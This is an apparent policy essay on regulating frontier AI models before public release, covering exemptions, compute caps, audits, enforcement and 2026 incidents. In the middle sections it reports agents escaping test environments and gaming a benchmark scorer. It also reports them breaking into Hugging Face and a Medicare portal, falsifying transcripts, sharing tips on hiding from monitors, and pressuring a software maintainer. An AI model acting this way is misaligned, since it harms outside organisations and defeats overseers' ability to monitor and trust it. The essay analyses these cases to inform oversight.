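American law already regulates some dangerous products before anyone sells them. Stix and colleagues write that a laboratory must register with the federal health department before it may possess certain pathogens and toxins. It must also submit plans for security, biological safety and emergencies, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. A company that wants to test a new pesticide generally needs an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency.

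The rules for new chemicals are lighter. A company that makes small quantities solely for research doesn't have to notify the agency, but it must assess the health risks and warn anyone who may be exposed. To test-market the chemical, it must persuade the agency that the trial is safe and state the maximum quantity and number of people involved.

These examples show that regulators can oversee research without waiting for a product. They don't show that most industries work this way, because Stix and colleagues chose cases in which the government regulates use before sale. The comparison with chemicals is also limited, because a small quantity of a chemical can usually harm only a few people, whereas a thief who steals one copy of a model's weights can make as many more as they like.

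### Research, secrecy and ordinary software

Staff may retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or make several variants for different jobs. Requiring a new safety assessment after every change would seriously slow research. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they are training, storing or using. Between reports, developers would disclose only decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious new risk. The law would then not need to define when a changed model becomes a new one.

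Stix and colleagues prefer "tripwires", under which a company takes extra precautions only once a model shows signs of a specified danger. Tripwires would burden research less, but as a legal duty they would again give companies a reason not to look for danger, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. Regular reports seem better as a basic legal duty, with tripwires reserved for more demanding precautions.

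Delaney and colleagues would allow a public summary of the risk that a model misbehaves on its own, but put details of protections against malicious staff in a confidential annex to protect secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company publicly reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. They would also keep such figures out of public reports, but admit that a company could still be embarrassed if regulators dislike what they find.

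The objection about ordinary software arises partly from careless definitions. Stix and colleagues found that several American state bills define deploying an AI system as using it. Under one Washington State proposal, a developer that used AI to assign tasks to its own engineers might have had to comply with rules against algorithmic discrimination. A high threshold for computing power or spending would exclude most companies and their internal tools.

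If Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, then nearly all of the company's software work involves a frontier model, including its payroll systems and websites. A duty to assess every internal use would therefore cover almost everything the company does. Legislators could avoid this by asking about only the most sensitive work. For example, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews.

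## The case for an exemption with conditions

Asking only about a model's most sensitive uses would spare a developer from assessing its payroll software. A conditional exemption also reduces the developer's duties, but only while the model is kept from the public and the developer meets conditions that protect everyone else. American securities law sets conditions of this kind for private share offerings, and EU law does so for contained work with genetically modified microorganisms.

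### Which duties to lift

Some duties exist for the benefit of a product's users, such as publishing instructions, explaining what a model does badly, or telling people that they are talking to a machine. These make little sense for Model A, whose only users work for the company that built it. Model B's forty customers do need to know the model's limits, but its developer can tell them privately.

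Requirements for security, risk assessments and incident reports mainly protect people who may never use the model, so a small audience is a poor reason to lift them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of its own models, argues that the misalignment it knows about, and any that appears only in certain contexts, is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of the models than through Anthropic's own use. If that is right, a law requiring risk assessments only for released models would miss most of this risk.

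Kwon and Casper add that developers already take safety and security measures for the models they sell, so the law would mostly require them to keep those measures inside the company. That is a fair point about Model A's developer. Model C's developer sells nothing and would have to start from scratch, but it could afford to do so on $2 billion a year.

A public report on a model is harder to classify because outside researchers and officials read it as well as users. Charnock and colleagues propose a delayed public summary, with a confidential version for the regulator, which would be a reasonable compromise.

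### Possible conditions

Most of the other conditions depend on notice to a regulator, since officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists. The notice could be a single confidential page stating the model's training compute and purpose, who has access to it, and whom to call.

Lawmakers could also cap the use of exempt systems. Limiting the number of users is simple but works poorly for AI agents, because one employee can run thousands of copies at once. A limit on computing power works better for agents.

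For models under restricted access, the important condition is a ban on onward supply. Without one, any of Model B's forty customers could build a public chatbot on the model, and the developer could still truthfully say that it had only forty customers. A less obvious case is a bank that uses Model B to answer emails from account holders. They can't log in to the model, but a hostile email can contain instructions that the model follows, so the ban should probably cover this use too.

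Retained liability means the developer is still liable for harm to outsiders and can't use the exemption as a defence in court. This condition needs no inspectors, but victims would still struggle to prove what happened inside the company. The law could help them by requiring the developer to keep logs and presuming carelessness if the logs are missing. It could also require insurance, which would matter most for Model C, whose developer has no income to pay damages with.

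Periodic reports would show the regulator how a model and its uses are changing. Kwon and Casper suggest that these reports include the underlying test data and methods, and that certain findings automatically trigger closer scrutiny. For incidents, Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a full account once the company has dealt with the problem. They also list questions that outsiders still couldn't answer after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A standard form could include these three questions.

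The last condition is an expiry date, which makes the developer reassess a model that may have moved from experimental to daily use. The right period depends on how fast models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A one-year exemption would cover as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate, or from 16 months to three years across METR's range, so six months seems safer.

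### What a model does and how much it runs

A conditional exemption needs a point at which the lighter rules stop applying. Kwon and Casper compare two kinds of trigger for setting that point. A functional trigger, which is a broader version of the task trigger, applies when a model performs important work the company relies on, reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. A mechanical trigger depends on something a machine can count.

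Functional triggers, which depend on what a model does, track the danger more closely. If Model A writes the training code for its successor, the duty applies even if the company calls the work research. But the company also decides how to describe what the model does. If engineers review half of the code that Model A writes, honest lawyers could disagree about whether the company relies on the model.

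Kwon and Casper give cumulative inference compute as an example of a mechanical trigger. This is the total number of operations a developer has used to run a model. A cap on it could leave plenty of room for testing and still apply to daily use within a month. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per active parameter to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. If Model A has 10^12 active parameters, each token takes 2×10^12 operations, and a cap of 10^24 operations would allow 500 billion tokens. A test programme with 10,000 tasks of a million tokens each would use 10 billion tokens, or 2% of the cap. If 2,000 staff and their agents used 10 million tokens each per day, they would reach the cap in 25 days.

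Kwon and Casper think such a limit would be harder to game than a functional trigger. It would also limit how much the model could run, and therefore how long it was exposed to theft, before full protections were in place. They accept that it may not track risk well. A model can break into a network with a tiny fraction of 10^24 operations, and the July break-in happened during a test. A fixed cap would also become looser as models became able to do more with each operation.

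Reinforcement learning also creates a problem, because a model produces enormous amounts of text while it trains. Counting that text would use up the cap before anyone did any work with the model. If the law ignored it, a developer could have the model fix real faults in the company's software, train it on the results and call all of it training. The count could instead exclude training in isolated environments and include anything that involves the company's real code or systems.

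A third kind of trigger depends on test results, such as signs of sophisticated deception or advanced biological skills. Kwon and Casper warn that companies might train models to pass the tests. For a basic exemption, it seems best to combine functional and mechanical triggers and end the lighter rules as soon as either applies. The compute cap would catch heavy use that a company had described too favorably, while the functional test would catch dangerous work that needed little computing power.

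### A sample clause

A short clause might put these conditions together as follows:

Under the conditional exemption, a developer need not publish user documentation or a model report for a frontier model that the public cannot use. The developer must notify the regulator within 14 days of finishing pretraining. It must also secure the model and its test environments, report serious incidents, and remain liable for harm to others. It must assess the model's catastrophic risks and report on them every three months once it (a) uses the model to develop AI, (b) gives the model access to sensitive systems, or (c) has spent 10^24 operations running the model and its variants, excluding training and tests in isolated environments. The developer may supply the model to at most 50 named customers, who must receive its documentation and may not let the public use the model or send it input. The duty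 to assess and report catastrophic risks also applies from the first supply. The exemption lasts six months. The developer may renew it by filing an updated report, and loses it by breaking any of these terms.

The table applies the clause to the three invented models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | Not required | Not required, but the forty customers receive it | Not required |
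| Notice, security, incident reports and liability | Required | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment and quarterly reports | Required once staff use it to develop AI, or after about 25 days of normal use | Required from the first licence | Required once staff use it to build the next model |
| Likeliest way to lose the exemption | The developer misses a renewal | One customer puts it in a public product | The developer never sends a notice |

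For Model A, the clause imposes nearly everything that full coverage would, except publication. Someone who wants a real exemption could fairly object that the conditions leave little of it. The clause relieves the developer of much more when a model is only tested in the laboratory for a few months, which is probably the case that most deserves relief.

Model B's developer depends on the good behaviour of forty other companies. It would need contracts that let it inspect how they use the model and cut off any company that opened it to the public. Under the clause, a customer with ten employees also counts the same as one with 100,000, so a regulator might want to cap total use as well as the number of customers.

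This clause covers Model C, which the revenue and market-entry triggers missed in the first section's comparison. But the model's developer has no product to launch, so it has little reason to contact the authorities. The clause also leaves "sensitive systems" undefined. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have narrow powers to revise such details by rule, which would be quicker than returning to the legislature.

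### Whether anyone can check

The objection that outsiders cannot check compliance applies to these conditions too. Kwon and Casper make this objection in the most detail, identifying three gaps in current and proposed laws.

One problem is unclear scope. California and New York both have rules for models that developers use "extensively" inside the company, but neither state's law defines the word. It could refer to hours of use, the number of tasks, or how much the company depends on the results. The sample clause gives a number for computing power, but "uses the model to develop AI" is still somewhat open to interpretation.

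Another gap appears when a company assesses a model once and then keeps changing it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January, then is given new tools and fine-tuned daily in February. By March it may be able to do much more, although the company considered each change too small to report.

Small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a report. Suppose a developer reports only changes that raise a model's score on a dangerous task by more than 5%, and weekly retraining raises the score by 2% each time. No single week requires a report, but after 26 weeks the score is 67% higher (1.02^26 ≈ 1.67). The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one the developer assessed, not with the previous week's.

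The third gap, raised earlier, is that a regulator must know whom to ask before it can demand documents. New York's register, where developers must renew their entries every two years, helps identify companies but doesn't list their internal models. Companies are probably easier to find than models, because training above 10^26 operations takes a great many chips and a lot of electricity, and Model C's developer would find it hard to spend $2 billion a year unnoticed. Once officials know the company exists, they can ask it to list its models.

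### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Outside reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how well checking works when a company cooperates. An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw the draft with and without its redactions, which lets a reviewer judge whether a company has removed anything important.

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines the August report's argument about misalignment. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

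Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

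Outside reviewers were therefore able to test Anthropic's reasoning and correct an impression the public version might have left. But they saw only what Anthropic had put in the report, so they could not establish that it was complete. Their agreement also holds only for a short time. If the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, a more capable model could raise the risk even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

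An earlier review suggests that unreleased models need closer inspection than public ones. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release. A reviewer of Model A could not rely on the absence of such reports, because no outsiders use the model.

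Greater access led to firmer findings, but the public could read less of the evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the evidence themselves, as a regulator with a legal right to the full version could.

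Even an honest company can miss incidents it should report, and preparing for outside review can help it find them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during security tests. It disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer, staff found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

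The August risk report contained similar admissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its security findings, describes an eleven-month gap, which the company had not spotted earlier, in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists another disclosure, about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures. But under a rule that relied only on self-reporting, regulators would have learned about the classifier gap almost a year late.

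Auditors would face a further limit even with full access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model can do well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them, and an auditor who visits Model A's developer can't look up whether the model might try to escape.

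An exemption should depend on conditions that an auditor can check. They can find out how many operations a model has used, who has an account, whether the weights are protected as promised, and whether the incident log matches the engineers' messages. Whether the model is safe is a matter of judgement. A law can require a company to explain its judgement and show it to outsiders, but the exemption shouldn't depend on an auditor certifying that the judgement is correct.

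### How to enforce the conditions

Registration is the least burdensome remedy and should apply to models as well as companies. A company could fail to register, so a regulator also needs the power to question any organisation with enough computing power to train a frontier model.

Audits and periodic reports work better together. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep continuous records of changes, tests and incidents, which an inspector can examine later. The inspector could pick a few weeks at random and compare the records with the quarterly reports. METR has already shown that one reviewer can examine several competitors during the same period. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. All four took part voluntarily, though, so a company with something to hide could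 have declined.

Access can go further. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, comparing them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, received such access at Anthropic in October, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

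Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its permission at any time. The last problem seems the most serious and the easiest for a legislature to fix. Bank supervisors, for example, get their authority from the law, so a bank can't make them leave. Independence will be harder to achieve while so few people understand frontier models and many of them know one another.

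Letting a company set the conditions for its own exemption is risky. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over the compliance framework that Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the framework contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a company needs room to adapt, but the law should set minimum conditions because an exemption with weak ones would offer little protection.

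Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because employees may be the only people who see a violation. California's provisions cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed that the company was undercounting Model A's use might fall outside that group. If an exemption depends on a compute cap, the protection should extend to anyone who works on the systems that count compute.

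An exemption would need more than one kind of penalty. Kwon and Casper mention fines scaled to revenue, a ban on outside releases until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe internal models. Model C's developer has no revenue, so a fine of 2% of revenue would cost it nothing, and a ban on releases would hardly affect a company with nothing to release. A fine of 2% of development spending would be $40 million. But if the company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected cost would be only $4 million, which it might accept to keep a project secret. Its executives would probably take personal liability more seriously.

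### What compliance would cost

Credible estimates of the cost are hard to find. Kwon and Casper say only that more intensive oversight would be more burdensome, and Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the burden but give no figure.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that Model C's developer employs ten people to keep records and write reports, and pays for six outside evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic. At $500,000 each per year, the sixteen would cost $8 million, or 0.4% of the developer's spending. That would be a heavy burden for a start-up with a budget of $20 million, but such a company couldn't train a model above the threshold.

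Delay could cost much more. If the developer had to stop work for two weeks while officials read a report, it would spend about $77 million on idle staff and computers. Strong security also slows research, because staff lose time working on isolated networks or waiting for permission to use a model. The government would have to pay for secure offices and for experts whom AI companies also want to hire. These costs support a clause that lets the developer keep working after it files its report and lets the regulator order a pause only if it finds a serious danger.

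## Harm from models that were never released

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. Defenders of a full exemption assume that a frontier model does little harm to the public if the public can't use it. The companies and their victims have since published enough detail to check that assumption against these cases.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

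In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests before a release to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs. The company had switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber work, as developers often do for these tests. It intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

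Two models took part, but most of the activity came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used it, for internal research, so it resembled a less widely used Model A. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which made it sound like a coming product. A week later the company added that it was an "internal-only research prototype and was never intended for public release". The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release that month, though the agents in the test used a version with reduced safeguards.

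On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in software that OpenAI hosted for them. They also improvised a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

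The agents were trying to cheat on a test that many of them could not pass honestly, and no person had told them to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's scoring system did not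 include the check they were trying to fool, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

Wijk and his colleagues, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined.

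The argument that exposure grows with the number of users is based on how many people have access to a model, and leaves out how many agents are running. In this case, one company launched tens of thousands of agents in a single set of experiments, and harm did not require a user with harmful intent.

### The damage, and who noticed it

The damage to Hugging Face was real but fairly small. The agents took credentials and some internal data, and the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Its later timeline covers about 17,600 actions by the agents, most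 of which failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

Agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own network and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The company paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

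The harm was far from catastrophic, apparently because the agents were only trying to get a better test score and because Hugging Face caught them. OpenAI's safeguards did little to limit it. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, though the change never reached the live software. An agent with a more destructive goal might have used the same access to do much more damage.

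Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts, and announced it on 16 July. The company could tell that autonomous agents were responsible but didn't know which model they ran on. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

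This sequence also weakens the second assumption behind a full exemption, that existing law covers the remaining harm. Hugging Face, a technology company with a capable security team, had detected and stopped the attack, yet on 16 July it would not have known whom to sue. It might have worked this out eventually, because its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. A hospital or a small business would probably have had less chance of working it out.

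Legal responsibility is also unclear, even when the developer is known. Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its author's control. Intent would be a problem for prosecutors, since OpenAI did not direct the attack. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

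### Signs that OpenAI missed

The first sign came on 8 May, two months before the break-in. During a training run, an agent couldn't finish a spreadsheet task without the internet, so it tried to get out of its environment and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. Around the same time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an early version of the message board.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the software they were using to communicate, and investigators then found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. According to the technical report, the people leading the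 response had not understood the significance of the message board, and some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A duty to report might not have prevented the break-in. Only about six weeks passed between the late-May observations and the attack, so quarterly reports like those in the previous section's sample clause could easily have come too late. Immediate incident reporting would be faster, but a company can report only what its staff recognise as an incident.

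Better safeguards would probably have made more difference. OpenAI later repeated parts of the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also concluded that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It was already monitoring most staff use of coding agents in a similar way, but not these tests. Stix and colleagues had predicted that internal models would run with weaker restraints than public ones, as happened in this case.

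### Other cases from 2026

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to study medical spending, and it broke in after failing to get non-public data from one agency. Because the agent had an ordinary research task, this break-in is harder to dismiss as a hacking test that got out of hand than the Hugging Face incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models.

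The agent read some non-public statistics but, as far as OpenAI and the government could tell, no personal information. Australia's deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. But officials closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and set up a taskforce. They also opened an inquiry. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), it would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach.

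OpenAI took almost three months to tell the government. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

In another case, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers. According to software developer Simon Willison's summary of the timeline, the agents began posting links there on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Fortune (2026) reports that they used the pages to share tips on cheating,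 hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

Outside researchers found this activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of rogue agents, according to Reuters. OpenAI confirmed it in September and said it was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm. The moderator still had to deal with thousands of unwanted posts, and the site was unavailable when SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) appeared. Neither OpenAI nor the European Commission had publicly said whether the agents ran on an unreleased model.

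OpenAI then began disclosing incidents under its own framework. The first six, disclosed in September, involved unreleased models in training and evaluation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In some, models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online. In October, it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not find or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

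In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, said that their models had hacked real-world systems during testing before deployment. The previous section describes the break-ins by Claude that Anthropic disclosed.

Outside researchers can also lose control of a test. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Stricter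 controls on how Anthropic's own staff use the model would not have prevented the incident, because the institute was running the test.

| Case | Status of the model | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Mainly an internal research model, with some activity by a public model in testing | Theft of credentials and private data, and the cost of repairs |
| Medicare portal, June | Internal | Access to non-public statistics, and closure of the portal |
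| German wiki, May to July | Not publicly known | Thousands of unwanted posts |
| Anthropic's and Meta's tests | In testing before deployment | Unauthorised access to real systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's test, July | Under outside research | None, according to the institute |

### How much weight the cases can bear

The table shows that models can harm outsiders while the public has no access to them. It can't show how often this happens or whether unreleased models are more dangerous than public ones.

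Most of the information comes from companies that chose to publish it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. OpenAI appears so often in the table partly because it searched its records and published what it found, so a company that did neither would look safer. After the wiki case, New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether it proved the need for mandatory disclosure. The case showed at least that outsiders sometimes find what companies haven't announced.

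Calculating an incident rate also requires the total number of runs. Suppose a developer reviews two billion internal runs and finds 20 serious incidents, or one per 100 million runs. To judge whether that is high, we would need the same figure for customers' agents, which no company in the table has published. The number of incidents is uncertain too. Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but much of it is unconfirmed, and they haven't linked most of the new sites to any company.

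Even a company's own records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, making it look as though they had run a different command. The falsifications were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Still, a conditional exemption might require an inspector to compare a developer's incident log with its transcripts, and the inspector would need a way to detect such changes.

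It is harder to blame the July incident on unreleased models alone because GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was also involved. Its agents ran code on one Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. But the version involved had fewer safeguards than the one on sale and was not available to customers. A law that exempted models used only internally would exempt the research model but not GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were taking the same test with reduced safeguards. This is a good reason to take seriously the broader definition of internal use that Delaney and colleagues prefer, which includes released models when staff have a less restricted version.

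### Harms that need an audience

Other harms depend heavily on public access. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

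If the allegations are true, these harms arose in conversations between the chatbot and people who could open it whenever they liked. A service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many children and many people in a crisis. Model A's 2,000 users are all employees of one company. Some may be vulnerable too, but there are far fewer of them, and the company knows who they are. Keeping a model private prevents nearly all harm of this kind, so the argument that exposure grows with the number of users is strong here.

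The expected harm from a model in a year is roughly the harm involving its users, plus the harm from agents doing things nobody asked them to do, plus the risk that somebody steals the weights. The first is the number of users times the average harm per user, including harm that users suffer and harm that they cause deliberately. The second is the number of hours that agents run times the average harm per hour. Keeping the model in-house makes the number of users very small, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the hours that agents run, and it may increase the harm per hour if internal agents have fewer safeguards.

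Suppose customers' agents run for 50 hours for every hour that the developer's own agents run. Suppose also that safeguards make each hour of customers' use 100 times less likely to lead to a break-in. The developer's agents would then cause twice as many break-ins as the customers' agents. OpenAI's hundredfold figure comes from a hacking test with many tasks that no model had solved, so the difference in everyday work may be much smaller. With a tenfold difference, customers' agents would cause five times as many break-ins as the developer's.

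The risk of deliberate misuse depends less regularly on audience size. A larger audience will include more criminals, but one skilled criminal with a capable model could do more damage than thousands of careless users. Audience size (*N*) therefore matters less for this risk than who the users are and how well the developer has vetted them. None of the 2026 cases involved an outsider stealing a model's weights, so they provide no evidence about theft.

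Lawmakers could reasonably wait until public release before applying rules on child safety or medical advice. Rules for agents that act on their own may need to apply before even internal use begins, because OpenAI's agents first escaped during training. The sample clause in the previous section has a similar weakness, because its cap on computing power excludes training and tests in isolated environments, where the July agents were supposed to be. Only the clause's basic duties, to secure test environments and report serious incidents, would clearly have applied to them from the start. The exclusion for isolated environments should probably end as soon as a developer learns that its agents have escaped.

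## Whether limiting access to chosen businesses protects anyone else

Exempting restricted-access models from public rules means relying on vetting and contracts instead. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best-documented example of how well this works.

### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access to Mythos Preview. They were to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Mythos Preview was therefore a commercial product like Model B, though its terms limited it to cybersecurity.

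Anthropic voluntarily kept the model from the public, largely because of its hacking skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that the company's scaling policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, did not require this. The published card runs to more than 240 pages, which shows that a developer can document a restricted model publicly if it wants to.

In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it only to what it called "trusted partners". Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the latest pair, which share one underlying model.

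If the law applies to the underlying model, the public release of Fable triggers every duty, and an exemption for Mythos has no effect. If it applies to each version separately, the version with fewer safeguards could escape duties that apply to the safer one. Lawmakers could avoid this by denying the exemption to every version of a model if any version is on public sale.

### Governments and the guest list

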